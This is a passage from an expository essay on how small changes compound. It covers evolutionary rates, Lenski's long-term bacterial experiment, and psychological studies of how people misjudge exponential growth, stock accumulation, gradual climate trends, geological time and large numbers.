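Palaeontologists call this lack of net change stasis. In 1972 Niles Eldredge and Gould made it central to their theory of punctuated equilibrium. They argued that a typical species hardly changes for most of its existence, and that most change happens in brief episodes when a new species branches off.

"Brief" here means brief in geological terms. A single layer of rock often represents several thousand years, so a change that took that long looks instantaneous in the fossils. Gould once described such an episode as lasting 1% or less of the time the species later spends in stasis, so a species that lasted five million years could have taken 50,000 years to form.

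Gould had an example from his own work on Bahamian land snails. On a mudflat on Great Inagua, he and David Woodruff collected shells that graded smoothly from an extinct species into a living one. The geochemist Glenn Goodfriend later dated them and found that the younger a shell was, the closer it was to the modern form. The transition took between ten and twenty thousand years. A reporter for *Science* took this gradual change for an exception to punctuated equilibrium. Gould told him that it confirmed the theory, because all the shells lay on one mudflat and would have ended up in one layer of rock.

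The gradualist reply follows almost directly from this example. Dawkins argued in *The Blind Watchmaker* that Gould was attacking the belief that evolution moves at a constant speed, which no serious evolutionist held, and that change spread over thousands of generations is still gradual. The philosopher Kim Sterelny points out in *Dawkins vs. Gould* (2001) how much the two men agreed on. Both thought that complex organs come from long series of small changes, because a large random change nearly always does harm. A horse that suddenly grew a horn, for example, would also need a stronger skull and neck to carry it.

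According to Sterelny, Dawkins and Gould differed in what they thought most needed explaining. Dawkins was impressed by selection's power to build adaptations, while Gould was struck by how little the basic designs of animals had changed over immense periods. Gould was also sympathetic to the idea of selection among species. If species barely change once they have formed, a long trend may depend on which of them survive and branch, and small improvements within each species may contribute little. Experiments on guppies cannot settle this disagreement about whether small changes build large ones, as Reznick and colleagues acknowledged.

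Gingerich accepted the punctuated pattern but thought ordinary selection could explain it. He argued that lineages reach limits on how far they can change. The smallest and largest living mammals differ by about 100 standard deviations of body weight. Lineages that start in the middle and take random steps of a tenth of a standard deviation would fill this range in about 65,000 generations, less than 1% of the roughly ten million generations since modern mammals appeared. After that, their size can keep changing, but only within the same limits. The calculation covers only body size and treats the limits as fixed.

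### The million-year wait

Uyeda, Hansen and colleagues (2011), in *The million-year wait for macroevolutionary bursts*, tried to join the two time scales. They assembled about 8,000 measurements of body-size change in mammals, birds, lizards and snakes from historical studies of living populations, fossils, and comparisons between living species.

Uyeda and colleagues found that changes stayed within limits and did not accumulate over intervals of less than a million years, but that differences grew with time over intervals from one million to 360 million years. The best-fitting model combined small fluctuations within limits with rare, large bursts of change. Uyeda and colleagues suggested that the fluctuations follow local conditions within one broad way of life, which biologists call an adaptive zone, and that a burst marks a permanent move to another zone.

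The biologist Jerry Coyne discussed the paper in *Want evolutionary change wait a million years* (Why Evolution Is True, 2011). He was not convinced by this explanation and wanted the pattern tested on traits other than body size. The length of the wait is also less certain than the title implies. When De Lisle and Svensson fitted a line with one bend to the body-size records, the bend came at about 72,000 years.

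A much larger comparison suggests that lasting change is rare and slow. In *Convergence in the size and frequency of macroevolutionary peak-shifts*, Pagel, O'Donovan and Meade (2026) analysed the body sizes of 21,374 vertebrate species on evolutionary trees. They inferred 2,408 large shifts in size, in about 5.9% of the branches. The median shift was a factor of 1.35 per million years, or 0.3 darwins. At this rate, a lineage of one-kilogram animals would gain 350 grams in a million years, or about a third of a milligram a year. A population evolving at 10,000 darwins would change by the same amount in 30 years.

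The 0.3 darwins is an average over a whole branch of the tree, and most of the change may have happened in a small part of that branch. Pagel and colleagues think it plausible that many shifts coincided with the origin of a species and were followed by long periods of relative stasis. But in another study, of 66 vertebrate groups covering almost 10,000 species, models with rapid pulses explained the data best in only about a third of the groups, according to TheScienceBreaker's *The sudden sprints of evolution*.

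In principle, bursts need no special mechanism. In a doctoral thesis at Sheffield, Rombaut (2023) found that a simple model of ordinary evolution within populations can account for the pattern in body size. The model requires a rugged adaptive landscape, where several separate combinations of traits work well and those in between work badly. A population then stays near one good combination for a long time, however fast its traits fluctuate around it.

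### Sixty thousand generations of bacteria

Guppies and finches live in changing environments, which may be the only reason they don't keep evolving in one direction. In 1988 Richard Lenski began an experiment that removes this problem. He started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain and kept them in flasks with a small, constant supply of glucose. Every day the laboratory moves 1% of each culture into fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations it freezes a sample of the bacteria, which can later be revived to compete with their descendants.

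The measure of fitness is the growth rate of the evolved bacteria divided by that of a rival strain in the same flask. In 2013 Michael Wiser and colleagues compared two formulas for the results up to generation 50,000. One was a power law, in which fitness $w$ relative to the ancestor after $t$ generations is

$$w = (1 + 0.00515\,t)^{0.095}.$$

It rises forever but more and more slowly, and each doubling of the time eventually adds only about 7%. The other formula, which biologists call hyperbolic, flattens towards a ceiling of 1.70, unlike the hyperbolic growth that reaches infinity at a finite date.

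| Generations | Fitness by the power law | Fitness by the formula with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.26 | 1.22 |
| 10,000 | 1.46 | 1.49 |
| 50,000 | 1.70 | 1.64 |
| 60,000 | 1.72 | 1.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.25 | 1.70 |

The two formulas differ little over the first 10,000 generations, so early data could not have shown whether there was a ceiling. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) tested both formulas on later generations with more than 1,100 new competitions. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, fitness rose by 5.1%, compared with the 3.9% predicted by the power law and the 1.3% predicted by the formula with a ceiling. The study detected no slowing over this period, though the gains were too small for a sensitive test.

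The result covers only nine of the twelve populations, because the standard test no longer works on the other three. One of those three had evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical in the medium that the ancestor could not use, and a smooth fitness curve is little help in predicting when such a novelty will appear. Fitness is also relative, and *The stagnation paradox* (2021) warns that a strain that wins in competition does not necessarily grow faster when it is alone in a flask.

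Even so, these bacteria live in a constant environment, so selection keeps its direction, and the population keeps its successful mutations for tens of thousands of generations. Neither was true of the guppies and finches. The bacteria's gains still shrink, because a helpful mutation tends to bring a smaller advantage to bacteria that are already fitter, and because lineages with different helpful mutations compete, which holds each of them back.

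Fitness rose 26% in the first 2,000 generations. Someone who assumed the same percentage gain in every later 2,000 would have predicted a thousandfold increase by generation 60,000. Adding 26% of the starting fitness each time would have given a factor of nearly 9. The power law gives 1.72, so both predictions are too high, the compounded one by far more.

Small changes therefore compound into large ones only if they last and continue in the same direction, and the size of the total change depends on whether the later steps are as big as the early ones. A rate measured over a short period doesn't show any of this, but a longer series can. Lenski and colleagues report that a power law fitted to only the first 20,000 generations, which extrapolated the slowing as well as the growth, accurately predicted the later gains. Finding out whether the growth rates of technologies have held up for longer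 requires the records of those technologies.

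## Experiments on judging exponential growth

Projecting the early gains of Lenski's bacteria forward gives far too high a figure, but in psychological experiments on exponential growth, people usually guess too low, sometimes by a factor of fifty or more. The experiment that made this bias famous is weak evidence for it, but some later experiments provide much stronger evidence.

### A pollution index with no stated rule

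In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people five years of values from an air pollution index and asked them to predict its 1979 value by intuition.

| Year | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 | 1973 | 1974 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 3 | 7 | 20 | 55 | 148 | ? |

The numbers are the first five powers of $e$, rounded, so each is roughly 2.7 times the one before. Wagenaar and Sagaria gave 25,000 as the correct answer for 1979. About 90% of the answers were less than half of that, and two thirds were less than a tenth.

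Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, called the study seriously flawed, although researchers cite it more and more. One flaw is that the stated answer, 25,000, is 13.5% higher than the correct one, which is the tenth power of $e$, or 22,026. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives the correct figure for the same five numbers, but later writers kept repeating 25,000. The error hardly changes the result, because an answer of 2,500 is still too low by a factor of nearly nine.

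Hamann's other objection is more damaging. The question did not tell participants that the index would grow exponentially, and five numbers cannot settle the matter. If $n$ is the number of years after 1970, the formula

$$3 + 4n + \frac{9n(n-1)}{2} + \frac{13n(n-1)(n-2)}{6} + \frac{23n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)}{24}$$

produces all five numbers exactly and reaches 4,353 in 1979. Nobody would work this out by intuition, but someone who answered 4,353 would have continued the series without a mistake and still landed among the 90%. A participant may also have reasoned that no town would let its air get seven thousand times dirtier in nine years. The experiment shows that people predict less growth than an exponential extrapolation does, which is not the same as misjudging exponential growth.

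The formula above is a polynomial, a sum of powers of time. In *Perception of inflation*, Jones (1984) argued that people extend a growing series in roughly this way. He was answering a study by Keren, who had followed Wagenaar in assuming that people perceive the growth as exponential but underestimate its strength. Jones found that a polynomial accounted for Keren's results better. A polynomial with positive powers eventually falls behind any growing exponential, so both theories predict low answers, and we can't use low answers alone to choose between them.

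An experiment escapes Hamann's objection if it tells people how the quantity grows, so that only one answer is right.

### A million cases in thirty days

In *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), Schonger and Sele report an online experiment they ran on 25 and 26 March 2020, while Switzerland's schools and non-essential shops were shut because of the coronavirus. The participants were students at Swiss universities, most often of law, medicine or architecture. Schonger and Sele excluded students of mathematics and the sciences. One group read that 974 people in a country were infected and that the number grew by 26% a day, then estimated how many would be infected in 30 days. Schonger and Sele asked participants not to use a calculator and paid them all the same fee, regardless of accuracy.

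The correct answer is $974 \times 1.26^{30}$, or 999,253. The median answer was 15,000, which is too low by a factor of 67. Adding 26% of the original 974 every day would have given about 8,600, so the median answer was much closer to the result of simple addition than to that of compounding.

Another group read that the number of infected people doubled every three days, which describes the same growth. Their median answer was 256,000, which is still too low but 17 times the other group's. Ten doublings can be done in one's head, and starting at 1,000 and doubling eight times gives 256,000. Perhaps the doubling time helped partly because it led people to calculate, and the typical participant stopped two doublings short.

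During a real epidemic, participants might have expected growth to slow before the 30 days were over, whatever the question said. This is a milder form of Hamann's objection. But both groups read about the same outbreak, so such an expectation cannot explain why their answers differed by a factor of 17.

Everyone also judged a slower outbreak, which grew by 9% a day or doubled every eight days.

| Growth as stated | Correct answer | Median answer | Share of answers too low |
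|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |
| 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |

Errors were much smaller for slower growth, and with the doubling time the median answer was slightly too high. Exponential growth bias therefore does not appear in every question about exponential growth.

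Schonger and Sele recommend estimating the doubling time by dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate. At 26% a day, this gives 2.8 days instead of 3, which leads to an estimate of about 1.8 million cases after 30 days. That is 78% too high, but far better than an estimate of 15,000.

People did even worse at judging the benefit of slowing the outbreak. Participants were told that hand-washing and social distancing would cut the growth from 26% a day to 9%, and estimated how many infections the country could avoid in 30 days. The correct answer is 986,330. The median answer was 8,600 in the group given growth rates and 82,000 in the group given the same change as doubling times. About nine in ten participants guessed too low.

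Underestimating the fast outbreak explains only part of this error. The number of infections avoided is the fast total minus the slow total, so participants with consistent beliefs would have answered with the difference between their own two estimates. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, checked this among people who saw the question about avoided infections before the other two. When growth was described with growth rates, 66% of them gave a number smaller than the difference between their own estimates, and when it was described with doubling times, 76% did. This matters outside the laboratory because people more often have to choose between faster and slower growth than between growth and none.

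### Asking for days instead of cases

Two other groups in the same experiment read about the same outbreak but estimated how long it would take to reach a million infections, instead of the number of cases. The median answer was correct, at 30 days, whether the question gave the growth rate or the doubling time. Among participants given the growth rate, 42% overestimated the time, while 90% of those asked for the number of cases had guessed too few. Slowing the outbreak would gain the country about 50 days, and the median estimates of this gain were also close, at 60 days with growth rates and 50 with doubling times.

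These results may overstate the improvement, because errors look small when measured in days. Someone who expects the millionth case on day 33 instead of day 30 is wrong by only 10%, but the same belief implies only half a million cases on day 30. Luck may also have helped the group that read growth rates. Its median answers to the three questions were 30, 90 and 60 days, which look like guesses of one, three and two months, and the correct answer to one of the questions happened to be a month. The group that read doubling times gave medians of 30, 80 and 50 days, which are all correct to the nearest day and harder to explain by luck.

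A public health office could use this finding at no cost by announcing that distancing would delay the millionth case by seven weeks. The experiment did not test whether such wording changes what people do.

### Two formulas for the error

If the bias had a fixed size, one could correct for it. Economists and psychologists have proposed two formulas that might supply the correction. Both describe the answers people give, without claiming to describe how they think. Let $\kappa$ be the starting amount, $\rho$ the growth rate per period and $t$ the number of periods, so that the true total is $\kappa(1+\rho)^t$. Wagenaar and Sagaria proposed that people believe the total will be

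$$b(t) = \alpha\,\kappa\,(1+\rho)^{\beta t}.$$

The exponent $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1 and weakens the growth. If $\beta$ is 0.2, ten doublings look like two. The multiplier $\alpha$ is at least 1 and raises the whole curve. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that in the earlier experiments $\alpha$ was 1 or slightly more and $\beta$ was typically below 0.2.

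The economists Levy and Tasoff proposed instead that people mix compounding with plain addition:

$$b(t) = \lambda\,\kappa\,(1+\rho)^t + (1-\lambda)\,\kappa\,(1+\rho t).$$

A person whose weight $\lambda$ is 1 judges correctly, and one whose weight is 0 adds the same amount every period.

If the bias is stable, Schonger and Sele's medians should give the same value for fast and slow growth. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 and solving each formula for its remaining unknown gives these values.

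| Growth as stated | Exponent $\beta$ | Weight $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | 0.39 | 0.006 |
| 9% a day | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Doubling every 3 days | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Doubling every 8 days | 1.05 | 1.20 |

Neither value is constant across questions. If the bias measured on the 9% question also applied to the 26% question, the median answer there would be about 78,000 using the exponent, or 157,000 using the weight, but it was 15,000. Using medians doesn't explain the mismatch. In both formulas, a person with a higher value gives a higher answer to every question, so the median answer should always come from the person with the median value.

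If $\alpha$ can vary too, Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula matches both growth-rate medians exactly, with $\alpha$ at about 2.7 and $\beta$ at 0.25. But a formula with two adjustable numbers can easily match two medians, and an $\alpha$ of 2.7 implies that people think the outbreak starts with 2,600 cases, even though the question gives the number as 974.

The formulas also mispredict answers to the question about time. An exponent of 0.39 implies that people would expect the millionth case after 76 days, and a weight of 0.006 implies 52 days, but the typical participant said 30. The size of the error therefore depends on how fast the quantity grows, how the question describes the growth and whether it asks for an amount or a date. When people estimate a future total from a growth rate, they mostly guess too low, and faster growth makes the error worse, but no standard multiplier can correct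 their forecasts.

### Ponds, falling numbers and graphs

Growth rates and doubling times are numbers, and few people have a feel for large numbers. In *The pond-and-duckweed problem* (1979), Wagenaar and Timmers therefore ran three experiments that showed growth directly, as duckweed spreading over a pond. People still underestimated it. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues conclude from this work that people extrapolate exponentially but with too small an exponent, as in Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula. If so, poor arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation, because the viewers had no numbers to multiply. However, they did have to guess that the spread would continue in the same way, and duckweed in a real pond runs out of water to cover.

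According to its title, the 1978 experiment found that people did not judge a series better when they saw more of it. This is weak evidence against the idea that people answer cautiously because five numbers are too few to show which curve the series follows. If that were the reason, seeing more numbers should have made them less cautious.

Reversing the series did help. Many growing quantities have an inverse that shrinks, as when the number of people per square kilometre rises and the land per person falls. Timmers and Wagenaar inverted the pollution index, so that it fell from 22,026 to 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403. The right answer for five years later is 3, which they expected readers to find easier to believe than a rise from 148 to 22,026. In their experiments, participants made much smaller errors with falling series, whether they saw numbers or graphs, and about a quarter of those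 who saw numbers met the statistical standard. Such a series cannot go below zero, so a person who knows only that it is falling fast can already guess close to the answer.

Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic axis, so people should be able to continue it by eye. Hutzler and colleagues tested this in April 2020 with 122 volunteers, who saw a graph of the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and estimated the number of cases on day 30. The vertical axis was either linear or logarithmic and ended at either 1,000 or 10,000. A linear axis up to 10,000 squashes the early part of the curve against the bottom of the graph, as happens when a newspaper plots a country with few cases beside one with many.

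For the two slowest of the five epidemics, people underestimated significantly less on the logarithmic axis. For the faster ones, the linear axis up to 10,000 produced the worst errors, while a linear axis suited to the data did about as well as a logarithmic one. On the logarithmic graphs, the length of the axis made no difference to people's answers.

But the growth in these graphs was not strictly exponential. To imitate the real epidemic, Hutzler and colleagues let the daily growth rate fall from 100% at the start to between 22% and 29% at the end. The points therefore curved towards the horizontal even on the logarithmic axis, and extending a straight line through the last few would have given too high an estimate. The most accurate answers, on the logarithmic graphs of the slowest epidemic, may be partly due to two errors cancelling out. Hutzler and colleagues also don't report telling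 participants how the growth would continue, so Hamann's objection applies here too.

Other experiments had found that logarithmic axes make people worse at judging exponential growth. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) suspected that the results differed because some researchers asked people to read a graph and others asked them to predict from it. They showed 95 students in Vilnius invented case counts for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic, on either a linear or a logarithmic axis.

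| Task | Correct with linear axis | Correct with logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Read off the cases in Spain on day 6 | 86% | 42% |
| Say when Spain's daily cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Predict which country the Czech outbreak would resemble | 60% | 96% |

Students made many of their reading errors by treating the logarithmic axis as linear. The point for day 6 lay halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000, which on a logarithmic axis means about 300, but many students read it as 500. Asked to predict the number of Czech cases on day 10, students with the linear axis guessed too low and those with the logarithmic axis guessed too high.

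Half of the students were studying computer science and half foreign languages, and at first the two groups did not differ significantly. Two slides of explanation then helped the computer science students more. With the linear axis, their average guess for the Czech figure rose from 414 to 615, while the language students' average rose from 282 to 406. The correct figure was 640. Mathematical training did not prevent the error, but apparently made it easier to correct.

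The predictions count as correct only if the Czech outbreak goes on to follow the Spanish one. The graph made this plausible but not certain, since a government could have stopped the outbreak on day 8.

### Knowing about the bias

At the end of Schonger and Sele's experiment, participants saw the question about fast growth again and guessed how most of the others had answered it. Among those given growth rates, 83% thought the others' answers were too low, as did 91% of those given doubling times. Most of these participants had underestimated the growth themselves, so knowing about the bias evidently did not prevent it.

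The result is less striking than it sounds, because people can believe that others are biased while trusting their own judgement. The belief also wasn't especially accurate, since 66% of the participants who had estimated a time thought that the others had expected the millionth case too late, when the median answer was exactly right. Some of them may simply have heard, in March 2020, that people are bad at judging exponential growth.

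*Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) examined how well people judge the accuracy of their own answers. The analysis covered 76 second-year business students at a German university who had studied compound interest the year before. They answered 14 questions about investments and savings without a calculator. After each one, they stated the probability that their answer was within 10% of the correct one. They earned more money if their answers and probabilities were accurate. On average, they gave themselves a 37% chance of being that close, but only 8% of their answers were, so they overestimated their accuracy even though they expected to miss more often than not.

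The students then answered the same questions with a calculator, which distinguishes those who could not do the arithmetic in their heads from those who did not know what to calculate.

| Type of question | Within 10% without a calculator | Within 10% with a calculator |
|---|---|---|
| One investment growing | 11% | 89% |
| The difference between two investments | 5% | 87% |
| An investment reduced by fees | 8% | 78% |
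| Savings paid in over several years | 2% | 10% |

When the students estimated the growth of a single investment, their errors came almost entirely from not having a calculator. They knew the right formula but could not work out a number like $1.07^{30}$ in their heads. Savings paid in over several years were harder because each payment grows for a different length of time. Most students did not know how to combine the payments, even with a calculator.

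The students were bad at judging how much the calculator would help on each type of question. Before using it, they said how much of a possible 15 euros they would pay for it on each question. They offered about 8.50 euros on average for every type, but the calculator was worth 8.23 euros to them on the simplest questions and only 1.62 euros on the savings plans. Even with the calculator, they thought they had a 59% chance of being right about the savings plans, when only 10% of their answers were correct.

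Schonger and Sele report that lessons about exponential growth reduced the bias somewhat in some experiments and hardly at all in others. Breaking the problem into steps seems more promising. In 2020, Lammers and colleagues reduced the bias by having people estimate the intermediate totals of an epidemic first, which, like a doubling time, lets people calculate the answer instead of guessing it.

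All these experiments forbade or discouraged calculation, except for the second half of the German one. Their results apply best to people who judge growth at a glance, such as a newspaper reader or a busy minister. A professional forecaster with a spreadsheet is more like the students with calculators, who got compound growth right when they knew the formula and gave wrong answers with some confidence when they did not.

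## Experiments on accumulation, gradual change and long time spans

People also misjudge growth that does not compound. In one experiment, most of a class of MIT graduate students could not tell from a graph when a shop had the most customers in it, although all of them had studied calculus and the answer needed no calculation.

### Stocks and flows

The usual illustration is a bathtub. The water in the tub is a stock, the water from the tap is the inflow, and the water going down the drain is the outflow. If $S_t$ is the amount in the tub after $t$ minutes, and $I_t$ and $O_t$ are the amounts that enter and leave in that minute, then

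$$S_t = S_{t-1} + I_t - O_t.$$

The water level in a bathtub rises as long as more water enters than leaves, even while someone is turning the tap down. In psychologists' bathtub puzzles, the flows don't depend on how full the tub is, so the water accumulates but doesn't compound. When Linda Booth Sweeney and John Sterman asked MIT graduate students to sketch the water level from graphs of inflow and outflow, only 36% got it right, according to *Building Blocks of Dynamic Systems*.

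Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, used a department store instead of a bathtub. They gave 173 students a graph of how many people entered and left the store each minute for half an hour. More people entered than left until minute 13, when the two lines crossed, and more left than entered after that. The store was therefore fullest at minute 13. It was emptiest at the end, because the net loss after minute 13 was twice the net gain before it.

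| Question | Correct minute | Students who answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| When did the most people enter? | 4 | 96% |
| When did the most people leave? | 21 | 95% |
| When were the most people in the store? | 13 | 44% |
| When were the fewest people in the store? | 30 | 31% |

The students could clearly read the graph. Their most common mistake, made by 29%, was to say that the store was fullest at minute 8, when entries exceeded exits by the widest margin. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, meaning that people expect a stock to have the same shape as its flows.

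They then tried to remove possible obstacles. A simpler version covered only 12 minutes and showed the numbers in one of four ways. The share of students who found the fullest minute was 52% with a line graph, 69% with bars, 54% with a table and 47% with a written description. Only the bars seemed to help, but that difference could have been due to chance. Changing the story to a bathtub or to two cars on a road also made no significant difference, though with only 13 to 18 people per story, the test could have missed a moderate one.

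Incentives did not help. Among undergraduates who could leave an hour-long session as soon as all their answers were right, 16% found the fullest minute on the first attempt, compared with 19% of those without this incentive. Learning that an answer was wrong helped, but slowly. About a fifth still had not found the fullest minute after six attempts, and none of them found it later.

Cronin and colleagues gave 37 undergraduates a task intended as a warm-up. A store starts empty, and each minute ten people enter and five leave. Asked how many people were inside after each of the first five minutes, 18 students got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 instead of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25.

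*Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* objects that coordinate systems and graphs may have hidden what participants understood. Participants also did poorly with the table and the written description, which counts against this objection but does not rule out some other problem with how the task presents its questions. *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* reproduced the failure with 400 participants.

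In their last experiment, Cronin and colleagues asked 282 students to graph the number of people in the store over time. In one version, the number leaving stayed constant while the number entering rose in a straight line. If the net inflow is 1, 2, 3 and 4 people in successive minutes, the store gains 1, 3, 6 and 10 people in total, so the correct line curves upwards. More than half of the students who saw this version got it wrong, and nearly all of those drew a straight line. These errors look like exponential growth bias, but the students only needed addition to find the right answer.

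The correlation heuristic works for exponential growth. If the net inflow doubles every minute (1, 2, 4, 8), the total grows from 1 to 3, 7 and 15, and soon almost doubles every minute too. Cronin and colleagues call this an accident, because no other pattern of growth has this property. This suggests that the two errors have different causes, and that someone who fails the department-store task may still judge a doubling quantity correctly.

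### When unusual weather becomes normal

Gradual change can also go unnoticed because people keep updating what they regard as normal. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how fast this happens with the weather. They picked out the posts about weather from 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week of the year, they used the average temperature from 1981 to 1990 as a reference. They then compared reactions to the same departure from the reference in places that had recently seen many such departures and places that had not.

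Unusual cold in cold weeks drew extra posts at first, but no longer did after more than five consecutive years of similar cold. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the period two to four years earlier. Unusual heat in humid places lost its novelty even faster, though Moore and colleagues had less data on this.

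Extreme temperatures still bothered people after they had stopped remarking on them. To check whether people had learned to cope, Moore and colleagues scored the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure.

A moving standard of this kind can hide a trend almost completely. Suppose the climate warms by 0.03°C a year, and people compare each year with the one five years earlier. After 50 years the climate has warmed by 1.5°C, but the latest year still seems only 0.15°C warmer than normal, which is far less than the ordinary variation between years. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated standard to 40 simulations of the American climate under high emissions and found that, on average, 26% of the years in this century would be cooler than people expected.

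The study measured what people found worth posting, not whether they would say the climate had changed if asked. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* points out that the study does not show any effect on beliefs about climate change, which depend heavily on politics.

### The lake that stopped freezing

The way a trend is presented also affects how large it looks. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 Americans about a fictional town where people skate on the lake in winter. Half saw a graph of the average winter temperature each year from 1939 to 2019, and the other half saw only whether the lake had frozen each year. Liu and colleagues generated the graphs in pairs, so that the correlation with time was equally strong in both.

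People who saw the lake record rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), the published version, reports a difference of 0.40 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. Oddly, people who saw only the lake record also rated the change in temperature higher (7.3) than people who saw the temperatures themselves did (6.6). In a further experiment with records from five real lakes, the ratings of climate impact were 7.8 among people who saw the lake records and 6.7 among those who saw temperatures.

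Liu and colleagues suspected that a yes-or-no record makes gradual change look sudden. In another experiment, with 398 people, 73% of those who saw the lake record reported a point where the pattern shifted, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The data contained no such point, because the chance of freezing had fallen steadily. In both groups, people who reported a shift rated the impact of climate change higher.

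A lake that no longer freezes may simply be sadder to think about than a rise of a few degrees. To test whether this affected the ratings, Liu and colleagues showed some participants the lake graph with the labels "above 29°F" and "below 29°F" in place of those for whether the lake froze. The neutral labels lowered the ratings when the trend was unclear but made little difference when it was clear.

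These ratings have no correct answer, so the experiments can't show that the people who saw temperatures underestimated anything. The lake record also showed people that the warming had crossed a threshold that mattered to the town. The temperatures didn't show this, because someone who sees an average winter temperature of 31°F can't tell whether the lake froze. The experiments do show that the same steady trend can look larger and more abrupt when people see it as a series of yes-or-no outcomes.

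### Putting the Earth's history in order

Researchers who study how students learn geology often ask students to draw a timeline. On a one-metre line representing all of Earth's history, the first known life appears at about 23 centimetres and the first dinosaurs at about 95. Most dinosaurs die out a centimetre and a half before the end, and our species occupies less than the last tenth of a millimetre.

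In *College student conceptions of geological time and the disconnect between ordering*, Libarkin, Kurdziel and Anderson (2007) collected timelines from students at four American institutions. Most put the formation of the Earth, the first life, the dinosaurs and humans in the right order, but the spacing was poor. *Deep time is, like, really, really deep, man*, an article from NCSE, which promotes the teaching of evolution, cites a study in which only 9% of American college students dated the first life to the then accepted range of 3 to 3.5 billion years ago.

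Kefyn Catley and Laura Novick (2009) asked university students to date seven events in the history of life. *Extreme Variability and Forward Telescoping in University Students' Estimates*, an account of that study, reports that the answers varied enormously and tended to place events too close to the present. Psychologists call this tendency forward telescoping and had previously found it for events within the past 50 years. Students with a stronger background in biology were hardly more accurate, even the 19 who had taken a college course on evolution.

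Some errors about when life began reflect missing knowledge rather than a failure of imagination. A student who has never learned the date has to guess, and the guess is little evidence of whether they could grasp the right date if they knew it. A badly spaced timeline also wouldn't necessarily make evolution seem impossible. Someone who thought life was 35 million years old, a hundredth of its minimum age, would still have allowed nearly a hundred times as long as Nilsson and Pelger estimated an eye needs to evolve. A few thousand years would be too short, but people who compress the Earth's history that much usually have religious reasons.

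### A million and a billion

People misjudge large numbers even when the numbers do not refer to time. In 2013 David Landy and his colleagues asked American adults to place numbers on a line that ran from a thousand to a billion. About half spaced them correctly. Most of the others put a million near the middle, although on a line one metre long it belongs a millimetre from the start. A million would be in the middle on a logarithmic scale, but these people spaced the numbers evenly within each half of the line, so they were not using one. They seem to have treated "thousand", "million" and "billion" as equal steps, like one, two and three.

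*Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on how the size of numbers affects opinions about public spending. In March 2020, 392 people rated how well a relief package would deal with the economic effects of the coronavirus. Raising the national total from 100 billion dollars to 2 trillion, a factor of 20, increased the average rating by about 10 points out of 100. Raising a payment to each taxpayer by the same factor, from 1,200 dollars to 24,000, increased it by 36 points.

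That comparison is not quite fair, as Boyce-Jacino and colleagues admit, because the national total paid for much more than cheques to taxpayers. Later experiments avoided the problem by stating the same costs in different units. In one, 401 people learned the prices of eight government programmes, then ranked them from memory and were paid for accuracy. Guessing would put 14 of the 28 possible pairs in the right order on average.

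| Prices stated as | Pairs in the right order | With national totals |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars per person | 19.2 | 17.9 |
| "Capitol domes" of 20 million dollars each | 19.9 | 18.3 |

The second row comes from a separate experiment with 399 people. Nobody has a feel for the price of a dome, so the improvement probably came from the smaller numbers rather than a familiar unit. In a fourth experiment, people chose which of two programmes to fund. They picked the cheaper one 69% of the time when they saw costs per person and 63% when they saw national totals. These gains are reliable but modest. Most of the ranking mistakes remained after the large numbers were removed, and presumably had more to do with memory.

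### A whole species changing at once

A person could understand addition, time and large numbers and still get evolution wrong. In a 2006 study, the psychologist Andrew Shtulman argued that many students picture a species as a single thing that changes as a whole. In one task, he asked them to shade drawings of moths to show how a population had darkened over many years. Someone who understands natural selection shades a growing share of the moths dark and leaves the rest pale. Many students instead shaded all the moths in a row the same, and made each row slightly darker than the one before.

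In this picture, offspring are born a little better adapted than their parents because the species needs to adapt, and differences between individuals don't matter. In Darwin's theory, selection works on those differences. Pale moths leave fewer offspring, so their share of the population falls without any moth having to change during its life. If all the moths in each generation were identical, none would have a slight advantage that could compound.

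Shtulman and Laura Schulz reported in 2008 that adults who accepted that members of a species vary were more likely to understand selection than adults who denied it. This is only a correlation, and learning about selection may instead teach people to notice variation. But it fits the idea that the obstacle to understanding selection is a belief about species rather than an error in arithmetic.

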